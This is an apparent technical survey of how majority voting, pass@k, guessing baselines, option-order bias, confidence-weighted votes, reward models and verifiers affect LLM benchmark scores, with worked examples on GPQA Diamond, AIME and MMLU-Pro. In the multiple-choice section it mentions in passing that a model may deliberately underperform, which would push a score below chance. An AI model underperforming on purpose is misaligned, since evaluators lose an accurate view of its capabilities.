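Shared mistakes can also become more common as models improve. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability to look for suspicious answer keys, and flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to converge on a plausible wrong option. The audit treats GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts can't reliably judge such specialised questions. If the keys are correct, a vote on these questions would be close to random for weaker models and reliably wrong for stronger ones.

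Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from benchmarks, but on most of the cleaned versions, no model answered every question correctly. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. With an error rate that high, the wrong answer must have been the more likely one on most questions of this type, so voting would have made these models less accurate on them.

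### Which benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU, GPQA and AIME 2025. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models are just as hard to tell apart but do not score near the attainable maximum.

To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get R, then calculate an index, exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation.

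The estimate that about half of all benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, this gives a saturation index of 0.79. Using 1,000 itself in the formula instead of its square root gives an index below 0.001. When they tested this choice, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation classes. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the estimate of how many benchmarks are saturated.

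The index also uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how close the scores are to the actual ceiling. Top models could all score 50% and still produce an index near 1. Voting might help a lot on such a stagnated benchmark if the errors were occasional slips.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the last two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only eight benchmarks had private questions.

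GPQA Diamond is saturated by any of these measures. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists top scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. The index for these three scores is 0.99, or 0.89 if the formula uses all 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 96.3%. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* also calls GPQA clearly saturated.

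At 96.3%, a model misses about seven of the 198 questions. If these include the six questions that the item-response audit flagged, voting could add at most about 0.7 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, according to LabIndex, that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 questions, so a model that misses only seven must match the answer key on more than half of those 16.

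Researchers expected the limit to come much sooner. A post from NYU on mistakes in GPQA proposed estimating the benchmark's ceiling by the rate at which experts agreed on the answers, 74%. The Diamond subset contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly, so its ceiling should be higher.

AIME has a different weakness, because each year's benchmark has only 30 problems, from two papers of 15. Once the vote is correct on 29 of them, the voted score is 96.7%, and it can rise only if the vote on the last problem also becomes correct.

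### Getting easy questions right every time

Near the ceiling, an evaluator may care more about how often a model slips than about whether its favourite answer is correct. Voting is a poor way to find out, since it removes the slips before anyone counts them. A stricter metric, written pass^k, gives credit only if all k samples are correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass^k on that question is p^k. On a question with two possible answers, the metrics compare as follows for five samples:

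| Chance of a correct answer | pass@5 | maj@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95.1% |
| 0.90 | almost 100% | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 83.7% | 16.8% |

An unlimited vote would score 100% in every row, but someone who asks once would get a wrong answer 1% of the time in the first row and 30% of the time in the last. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model scores 94.8% with one sample and 95.0% with an unlimited vote, but it answers only 90.3% of the questions correctly on all five tries.

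On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around this kind of metric. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes its 544 prompts, which most people can answer easily, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related variants. The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to be consistently right across both repeated runs and the variants in a family.

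The test covered 18 models. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and reached 100% on family pass@4, which allows retries. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

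These scores probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built the families from seed prompts, which they kept only if at least one of five models failed in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to a person. This selection affects the comparison between metrics less, because the same models answered the same prompts.

A model can fail a family of variants because of one slip or because it misses one variant every time, and a majority vote would fix only the slip. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbolic tasks. If a model misreads an image the same way in most samples, voting won't help either.

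## Voting on multiple-choice tasks near the guessing baseline

A model that scores 27% on four-option questions, where the guessing baseline is 25%, may be picking at random on almost all of them, or it may tend to pick the right answer on some questions and the same wrong answer on others. Majority voting doesn't change the expected score of random guessing, but it can raise or lower the score a lot when the model has such tendencies.

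### What voting does for a guesser

If a random draw settles ties, majority voting leaves a uniform guesser's accuracy at 1/c on a question with c options, however many samples the evaluator draws. The guesser picks each option with equal probability, so each is equally likely to win the vote. For example, with three votes on a four-option question, the correct answer gets at least two votes with probability 0.156. With probability 0.094, the three votes all differ and the correct answer wins the draw. The total is 0.25, the same as for a single guess.

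The guessing baseline changes with the voting rule. If the winner needs a strict majority, the same guesser scores 15.6% with three votes and 10.4% with five. If the grader accepts any tie that includes the correct answer, the guesser scores 43.8% with two votes.

A model that ignores the question but prefers one letter also averages 1/c if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, but they often aren't. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, where the correct answer is A in 28.9% of cases. A model that picked A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time would score 25.8% on these questions. A majority vote over unlimited samples would always return A and score 28.9%, a gain of three points without any knowledge of law.

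### Three benchmarks that start at 25%

An average near 1/c doesn't prove that a model is guessing. Consider three benchmarks of four-option questions, all with a single-sample accuracy of 25%.

On the first, every option has a probability of 0.25 on every question.

On the second, the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 on 40% of the questions, and each distractor (wrong option) has 0.20. On the other 60%, the correct answer has 0.15, one distractor has 0.45 and the other two have 0.20 each. The correct answer's average probability is 0.4 · 0.40 + 0.6 · 0.15 = 0.25.

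On the third task, the correct answer has a probability of 0.70 on 10% of the questions, and each distractor has 0.10. On the other 90%, the correct answer has 0.20, one distractor has 0.40 and the other two have 0.20 each. The correct answer's average probability is 0.1 · 0.70 + 0.9 · 0.20 = 0.25.

| Benchmark | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options equally likely | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
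| Correct answer leads on 40% of questions | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.1% | 40% |
| Correct answer leads on 10% of questions | 25.0% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 10% |

The limits differ by up to 30 points, but after five votes all three scores are within 2.3 points of each other. On a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a score near 25% has a standard error of about three points, so a few votes would probably not be enough to distinguish these cases. With 64 votes, the second and third scores are within two points of their limits.

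On a tenth of the questions, the third model knows the answer better than the second model does on any question, but voting puts its score far below the guessing baseline. A score well below the baseline requires answers that depend on the questions, as they do when a model has stable misconceptions or deliberately underperforms, so it can't come from uniform guessing.

### Near-ties

Voting can also need thousands of samples per question to reveal a model's slight preference for the correct answer. Suppose that on every question, the correct answer has a probability of 0.27, the strongest distractor 0.25 and the other two 0.24 each. This model scores 27% with one sample, 28.3% with five votes and 100% in the limit. By the two-standard-deviation criterion, separating 0.27 from 0.25 takes about 7,700 samples per question. A more direct estimate is that the correct answer needs about 3,500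 samples to have a 95% chance of beating the strongest distractor. A vote over 64 samples would still score below 40%.

Agreement among a few samples is weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. With five votes and four options, some option always gets at least two votes, and guessing uniformly at random produces three or more votes for one option 41% of the time. In open-ended maths, three of five answers rarely match by chance. In Yang and colleagues' small-model experiments, the winning option averaged only 42% of the five votes for Qwen and 58% for Gemma. Compressing the models to 4 bits lowered these shares to 35% and 48%, so near-ties became more common.

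### Attractive distractors

Test writers try to make distractors plausible, which encourages wrong answers to gather on one option. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered each question eight times with their reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. The ranges below cover the two models:

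| Benchmark | Answer format | Match rate if errors spread evenly | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 33% | 61–65% | 74–77% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 11% | 59–60% | 75–77% |
| AIME | Open-ended | Near 0% | 10–14% | 19–26% |

Wrong answers matched each other far more often than they would have if spread evenly. Reasoning raised the match rate for both models on all five benchmarks. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it, so the fact that reasoning leaves harder questions unsolved doesn't fully explain it.

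Reasoning also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%, so voting isn't necessarily worse for reasoning models overall.

### Preference for an option letter

An option may get the most votes because of its letter rather than its content. Suppose each option's probability is proportional to its weight. The correct answer has a weight of 3 and each distractor has a weight of 2, but the weight doubles for whichever option is labeled A.

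| Position of the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the strongest distractor | Limit of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 17% | Correct |
| B, C or D | 27% | 36% | Wrong |
| Each letter equally often | 33% | 22% | Correct |

If the benchmark spreads its correct answers evenly over the letters, this model scores 33% with one sample. Although the model has some knowledge of every question, voting with a fixed option order lowers the score to 25%, the same as guessing, because the vote always returns A. Voting over all four rotations of the options raises the score to 100%.

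Ovcharov measured such a preference by running the same questions four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and then D. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the content of the options, the four accuracies are the rates at which it picks each letter. These add up to 100%, so their mean is 25%, and a mean above that reflects content. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was given the options without the question and scored 29.2%. It answered A 92% of the time, which by itself would have produced a score of 28.7%.

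Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate a model's preference for certain letters from how often the order of the options changes its answer. They rotate the options so that each one appears once at every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes. The positional skew measures how unevenly the model's choices on those questions are spread across the letters. Multiplying the two gives exactly the unevenness of the letters chosen over the whole benchmark. Questions on which the model keeps choosing the same content add nothing to this unevenness, because that content appears once at every letter.

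Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models had lower flip rates. Flips caused by option order were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. On benchmarks with at least three options, putting every correct answer at the best letter instead of the worst raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 points.

### Voting over shuffled options

Shuffling the options between samples makes the vote settle on the option with the highest average probability across the orders. This helps if a bias toward certain letters or positions was keeping the correct answer from winning. Shuffling doesn't remove a bias toward a distractor's content.

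Ok and colleagues tested a small version of this by asking each question in one order and in reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for the outer letters does not. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In about nine in ten of these new cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other across the orders. Combining orders made those mistakes more consistent, as a larger vote would.

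Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested actual votes. They presented each of 1,700 questions from two benchmarks eight times: in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. The systems included six language models and two versions of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a supplied list of options. Compared with the average single presentation, voting over all eight changed accuracy as follows:

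| System | Gain from voting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.46 points |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.96 points |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.01 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 4.11 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.63 points |

Among questions on which a system chose the same option all eight times, the language models were wrong on 17.8–21.5% and Jev on 36.7–37.9%. On 21–22% of the questions in the legal benchmark, Jev switched between options without ever choosing the correct one, so voting couldn't select it.

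Shuffling may have contributed little to these gains. For comparison, Song and colleagues also sent each question eight times with the options in their original order. The share of questions on which Jev changed its answer was about 26 percentage points higher with shuffling, but its voted accuracy wasn't reliably different. These systems averaged between about 50% and 72% accuracy, so the results may not carry over to models near the guessing baseline. Each option also kept its original letter when shuffled, so the experiment can't separate a preference for letters from a preference for positions.

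Althoubi reports a much larger effect, found by Ding (2026). Majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding permuted the options, which suggests that much of the agreement between samples depended on the order of the options. The size of the drop is uncertain because students on a graduate course submitted the runs separately, without recording the exact model versions.

### Small models on hard science questions

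*When Self-Consistency Backfires* gives question-level results for two models close to the guessing baseline. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, both from 2024, answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times each at a temperature of 0.7. A question counts as hurt if a 64-sample vote has lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Questions hurt | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
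| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 47 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% | 46 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised both averages, because the gains were rarer but larger on average. A question with a 10% success rate can lose at most 10 points, while one whose correct answer leads with 40% can gain 60, and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. The largest losses came from questions where the correct answer was close to winning the vote. A 47-point loss requires a success rate of at least 47%, with another option chosen at least as often.

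Llama's average accuracy of 27.3% was near the guessing baseline, but its success rate varied across questions 17.1 times as much as it would have if every question had the same rate. On 37 questions, it was right at most 5% or at least 95% of the time. Strong agreement among its samples did not indicate a correct answer. At least three quarters of the samples agreed on 35 questions, and the most common answer was correct on only 28.6% of them.

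### Why coverage rises even for a guesser

Pass@k rises with k even for uniform random guessing, which has a 1/c chance of being right on a question with c options. Its pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/c)^k, which with four options is 76.3% for five guesses and 94.4% for ten. A majority vote over the same ten guesses is still right only 25% of the time. Komiyama and colleagues measured a pass@5 of 86.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA Diamond, less than ten points above the 76.3% from guessing.

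Guessing can be even more efficient if it never repeats an answer. Listing all four options always includes the correct one, while four random guesses include it only 68% of the time. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to open-ended questions, using a baseline that lists the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set regardless of the question. They compared it with repeated sampling on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used, and on 128 factual questions about people, places and other entities.

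Pythia-160M, a very small model, had solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. This increase does not necessarily show hidden ability, because every Pythia model did worse than the list of common answers up to the 1,000 attempts that Yona and colleagues examined. They also inspected ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the largest of these models, reached a correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine.

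A stronger model did beat the list. With 1,000 attempts per MATH problem, coverage was:

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Most frequent training answers | 73% |
| 10 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then frequent answers | 91% |
| 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97% |

To correct for guessing, Yona and colleagues subtract the list's coverage from the model's and divide by one minus the list's coverage. For Llama, this gives (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 89%. On the factual questions, the list eventually beat repeated sampling because some types of question had few possible answers, most of which appeared in the training set.

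### Testing whether a score exceeds chance

A uniform guesser's vote is correct with probability 1/c on each question, so the same test works for single-sample and voted scores. If a model answers x of N questions correctly, the one-sided exact binomial test gives the probability that a guesser would do at least as well:

P = Σ C(N, i) · (1/c)^i · (1 − 1/c)^(N − i), summed over i from x to N.

*CamSpokenNLI* (2026) applies this to a three-way language task with 114 predictions, where 47 correct predictions pass the usual 5% threshold (P = 0.047) but 46 do not (P = 0.070). On GPQA Diamond, a model needs 61 of 198 correct answers (30.8%) to pass. Llama-3-8B's voted score of 31.3%, or 62 correct answers, just passes (P ≈ 0.03).

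The number of questions matters here, not the total number of samples. Llama's single-sample score of 27.3% comes from 12,672 answers to 198 questions. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the score would be six standard errors above chance, which is strong evidence against uniform guessing on these questions. Whether the model would beat 25% on similar questions is less certain, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

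Bay and Yearick express this as an effective number of samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. If Llama's figure of 17.1 is a ratio of variances, it equals the denominator, and 64 answers per question are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. The standard error is then about 1.6 points, and the score is only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

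Repeated samples can show that a model isn't guessing even when its average accuracy is exactly 25%. On four-option questions, two answers from a uniform guesser match 25% of the time. On the second and third benchmarks above, they match 29.5% and 30.4% of the time. An evaluator could detect this difference with several hundred questions and no answer key. Shuffling the options between the two samples prevents a preference for one letter from producing the extra matches.

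An evaluator who has the answer key can also look for questions that a model gets right too consistently to be guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of ten correct answers in ten guesses on a five-option question at 0.0000001. Concluding that a model is guessing is less safe. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) notes that in student tests, wrong answers spread evenly over the distractors are consistent with guessing, but several equally attractive distractors can produce the same pattern.

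Reporting the best of several settings makes a high score by luck more likely. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) calculates that a random classifier scores above 55% on 273 two-option questions only 4% of the time, but that at least one of ten does so 37% of the time. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) therefore compares the best score among several prompts with the expected best score among the same number of random guessers. For ten independent runs on GPQA Diamond, that baseline is almost 30% instead of 25%. An evaluator who tries several temperatures or vote sizes and reports the highest score needs a similar correction.

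A model may score well above chance without understanding the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the correct answer 38.3% of the time when shown only the options from the Ukrainian examination. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight random orderings of the options, compared with the 0.2 expected from guessing. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had got right in at least five of the eight orderings. Haiku's score on the remaining questions fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options alone. Evaluators can check for this by giving the model they are testing only the options.

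Grading can also push a score below the baseline. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had eight small models reason before answering multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 57.6% when text patterns extracted the answers and 60.3% when a trained language model did. If a grader can't extract an answer from 8% of a guesser's responses and marks them wrong, the guesser scores 23% instead of 25%. A vote that drops those responses brings the score back to 25%, which would look like a two-point gain from voting.

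### More options and open-ended answers

More options lower the guessing baseline, so a given score is stronger evidence of knowledge. A uniform guesser scores 10% on ten-option questions, and its pass@10 is 65% instead of 94%. When questions have different numbers of options, *MuseBench* (2026) adjusts each result using

(a − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c),

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is zero for a uniform guesser and 1 for a perfect score. On this scale, voting moves the second of the three benchmarks from 0 to 0.20 and the third from 0 to −0.20.

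With more options, wrong answers can also spread across more choices, but they may not do so in practice. In Althoubi's results, two wrong answers matched about as often with ten options as with four. Correct answers can also be fragile even when the score is far above chance. On the 125 legal questions with 32 options, the two Jev versions initially answered 25 and 24 correctly, or about 20%, compared with a guessing rate of 3.1%. In at least one of the other orders, they failed to answer 11 and 16 of those questions correctly, respectively.

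Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, add options without writing new ones. They pool the options of several related questions and ask the model to match each question with its answer. For five GPQA questions, the pool has 20 options, so random guessing gets a given question right 5% of the time. The models answered without extended reasoning:

| Model | Four options | Pool of 20 |
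|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.7% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.9% |

The last two models score close to the baseline with four options and several times the baseline with 20. They could do this without knowing the answers, because a model that can tell which four options belong to a question, and then guesses among them, still scores 25% with 20 options. Models can often rule out unrelated options. On a reading test, Eltahir and colleagues replaced all the wrong options in the pool with correct answers to unrelated questions, and every text model scored at least as well as it had with four options.

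Asking a model to select every correct option lowers the baseline further. On one such test with nine options, *CyberSOCEval* (2025) puts it between 0.63% and 4.3%, depending on how the guesser chooses the number of options to select. Voting on each option separately can produce a combination that no sample contained. If three samples select A and B, A and C, and B and C, each option gets two of three votes, so the vote selects all three. With this rule, maj@k can exceed pass@k, which is impossible with an ordinary vote over whole answers.

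Open-ended questions usually bring the guessing baseline close to zero and let wrong answers vary far more, as the low match rates on AIME show. But a model can still guess without printed options when there are few likely answers, as Yona and colleagues found with lists of common answers.

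## Weighted votes, verifiers and mixed models

A method can exceed the modal-hit rate, the limit of a plain vote, only if it has some evidence of correctness besides how often an answer occurs. That evidence might come from the model's own confidence, a separate scoring model, a program that checks answers, or a second language model with different weaknesses. Most of these use extra compute, so a fair comparison gives the plain vote the same total compute.

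### Weighting the votes

A weighted vote adds up scores instead of counting samples. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the total depends on its probability multiplied by the average weight of the samples that give it. With two possible answers, a correct answer of probability p wins if p · w_C > (1 − p) · w_W, where w_C and w_W are the average weights of correct and wrong samples. Rearranged, this is

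p > w_W / (w_C + w_W).

Equal weights give the usual threshold of one half. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) works through a case in which correct samples weigh twice as much as wrong ones, which lowers the threshold to one third. If wrong samples weighed twice as much as correct ones, the threshold would rise to two thirds, so weights that favor wrong samples are worse than equal weights.

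Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, take the weights from the model's token probabilities. Their confidence measure is high where the model puts nearly all of its probability on one token. They average it over a whole chain of reasoning or over its last 2,048 tokens, and then either weight every vote or keep only the most confident tenth of the chains. With 512 samples per problem, accuracy in per cent on AIME 2025 and on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) was:

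| Model and benchmark | One sample | Plain vote | All votes weighted | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |

Weighting alone changed almost nothing, but discarding nine tenths of the chains changed a lot and sometimes made results worse. Each benchmark has only 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's gain on AIME and its loss on HMMT each amount to about one problem, and DeepSeek-8B's gain to about four. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that weights of this kind barely changed the results of voting over 128 samples, except when aggressive filtering left few votes to count.

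Weighting votes by confidence is weak because the confidence scores can be unreliable. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct sample scores higher than a wrong sample for the same problem, where 50% is chance. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, the rate for confidence over the last part of the chain was 56.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. With Ministral3-14B it was only 34.9%, so wrong samples usually had the higher confidence.

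Their alternative tests whether an answer survives a second attempt. They cut each chain after three quarters of its tokens, let the model finish it again, and compare the two final answers. An answer that comes back gets full weight. If the answers differ, both get a reduced weight. With only two possible answers, the differing pairs cancel out, and the correct answer wins if

p > r_W / (r_C + r_W),

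where r_C and r_W are the rates at which correct and wrong answers come back. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad these averaged 66% and 22%, which puts the threshold at about 25%. For Nemotron2-9B they were 45% and 37.5%, and the threshold only falls to 45%. The averages flatter the method somewhat, because correct answers came back less often on problems the model found harder, which is where a vote most needs help.

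Weighting votes by prefix consistency can raise accuracy above a plain vote's plateau. On AIME 2025, Ministral3-14B levelled off at 57.6% with a plain vote and reached 61.6% with the weighted one. Iwase and colleagues also report that the weighted vote reached 99% of the plain vote's gain with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. Those ratios depend heavily on the 99% target. In the 21-fold case, GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, the plain vote needed 107,000 tokens for 90% of its gain and 2.5 million for 99%. At the 90% target, the weighted vote still used about half as many tokens as the plain vote. Nemotron3-30B was already close to its plateau on AIME 2025 with one sample, and there the extra text used more tokens than the weighting saved.

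A separate reward model, trained to score solutions, can also supply the weights. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, tested this on sets of eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the weighted vote scored 38.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.9% for the plain vote. With the solver's reasoning mode off, weighting by the same reward model raised the score on AIME 2024 from 18.1% to 26.5%. They suggest that learned scores help more when the solutions are weak or noisy.

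### Choosing the best-scored sample

Best-of-N scores N samples with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score, regardless of how often its answer appears. It can therefore recover a correct answer that appeared only once, but it can also return a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, and a larger N brings more chances of that. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) observed this with a score based on the model's internal states. Accuracy fell as N grew because a few samples with abnormally high scores decided the outcome, whereas scattered errors tend to cancel out in a vote.

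Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, combine the two approaches:

1. Sample N answers and group the equivalent ones.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold.
3. Score the remaining answers with the reward model and return the best.

An answer's frequency matters here because a reward model can have a low average error and still score rare answers badly. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error over the model's samples is 0.01. The score of an answer that makes up 25% of the samples can then be off by at most 0.2, since 0.25 · 0.2² = 0.01, while the score of an answer that makes up 1% can be off by 1, the full range.

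Their theorems concern the worst case. Majority voting can keep losing by a constant amount however many samples it gets, because on some questions several wrong answers are each more probable than the right one. Best-of-N also fails with too few samples, since the right answer may never appear. With more samples and an imperfect reward model, its worst-case loss grows roughly with the square root of N until it reaches its maximum. The loss of Best-of-Majority stays below a bound that depends on the reward model's error and on how rare the correct answer is, but that does not grow with N. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a smaller loss.

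Best-of-Majority's measured advantage over plain voting is small. With 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, best-of-N scored 83.6%, plain voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4% depending on the threshold. Its top score is five problems better than plain voting, but that threshold was the best of five compared on the same test problems. Its lead over best-of-N is more convincing, because even the worst threshold got 12 more problems right.

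The method can also fail if the threshold is too high. A threshold of 1.5% removes a correct answer that makes up 1% of the samples before the reward model can score it. The theory sets the threshold at three quarters of the correct answer's probability, which nobody knows in advance.

A reward model can also write out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, but this takes a lot of compute. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) checked each solution from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 32 times with a fine-tuned copy of the same model. At an equal number of solutions, the verifier beat the vote. But they allowed each check twice the length of a solution, so one checked solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. Measured by compute, the verifier needed eight times as much as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result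 by 3.8%. The verifier helped most on hard problems. These results come mainly from 2024 models on 128 MATH problems, and a verifier that needs fewer or shorter checks would compare better with voting.

### A model that reads every sample

Instead of scoring solutions one by one, a language model can read them together and write a final answer. Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B to do this. The prompt contains the problem and eight attempted solutions, with an instruction to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model only when its final answer matches the key. In per cent, the results were:

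| Benchmark | One sample | Vote of eight | Untrained aggregator | Trained aggregator | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

The best results came from training on sets of eight in which the majority was wrong, mixed with a smaller number in which it was right. Training only on sets with wrong majorities gave 46.1% on AIME 2025, and training on every available set gave 46.7%. The extra training data doesn't explain the gain by itself, because training the solver on the same problems raised its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2025 to only 37.2%.

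The aggregator keeps its advantage when the methods are compared by generated tokens. On AIME 2025, it generated about 3,200 tokens per answer, compared with about 10,600 for each solution, so aggregating eight solutions took less than a third of the tokens needed for a ninth. It still beat a plain vote over 16 solutions on three of the four benchmarks. This comparison doesn't count the compute used for training or for reading the eight solutions.

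Unlike a vote, an aggregator can return an answer that none of the samples contained. In one published example, all eight attempts were wrong, and the aggregator switched between 508, which one attempt had given, and 510 before settling on 510, the correct answer. Pass@8 is therefore not a strict upper limit on the aggregator's accuracy, although its average accuracy stayed below pass@8 on every benchmark.

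The gains were largest when the eight attempts disagreed. When most of them gave the same answer, the aggregator did about as well as the vote, so it does little to correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

### Exact verifiers

An exact verifier, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, removes the problem of selection. The system generates and checks answers until one passes or the budget of k samples runs out, so its accuracy equals pass@k. For the small Llama model on MATH-500, that would mean 88% instead of the 45% from voting. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average and has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100.

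Bay and Yearick point out that few domains have a reliable check for correctness. A proof assistant can certify a formal proof. An answer key works, but only for questions that someone has already answered. Test suites are finite, so a wrong program may pass, and a learned reward model's score is only a proxy for correctness.

Even a small rate of false acceptances creates a new limit. Suppose a verifier accepts all correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. The first accepted answer is then correct with probability

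p / (p + f · (1 − p)).

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, 98% of the answers it accepts are correct on a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, but only 50% are correct on one that it solves 1% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't improve these percentages, because it adds correct answers and wrongly accepted ones in the same ratio. An imperfect verifier is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where repeated sampling could otherwise help most.

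### Votes across different models

Mixing models can change which answer is most common. Suppose one model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and a wrong answer, X, with probability 0.45. A second model gives the correct answer with probability 0.35 and a different wrong answer, Y, with probability 0.50. With enough samples, a majority vote on either model alone would almost always pick the wrong answer. If neither model gives the other's wrong answer, an equal mixture gives the correct answer with probability 0.375, Y with 0.25 and X with 0.225, so the correct answer wins a large vote. Mixing would not help if both models had the same wrong answer as their most common one.

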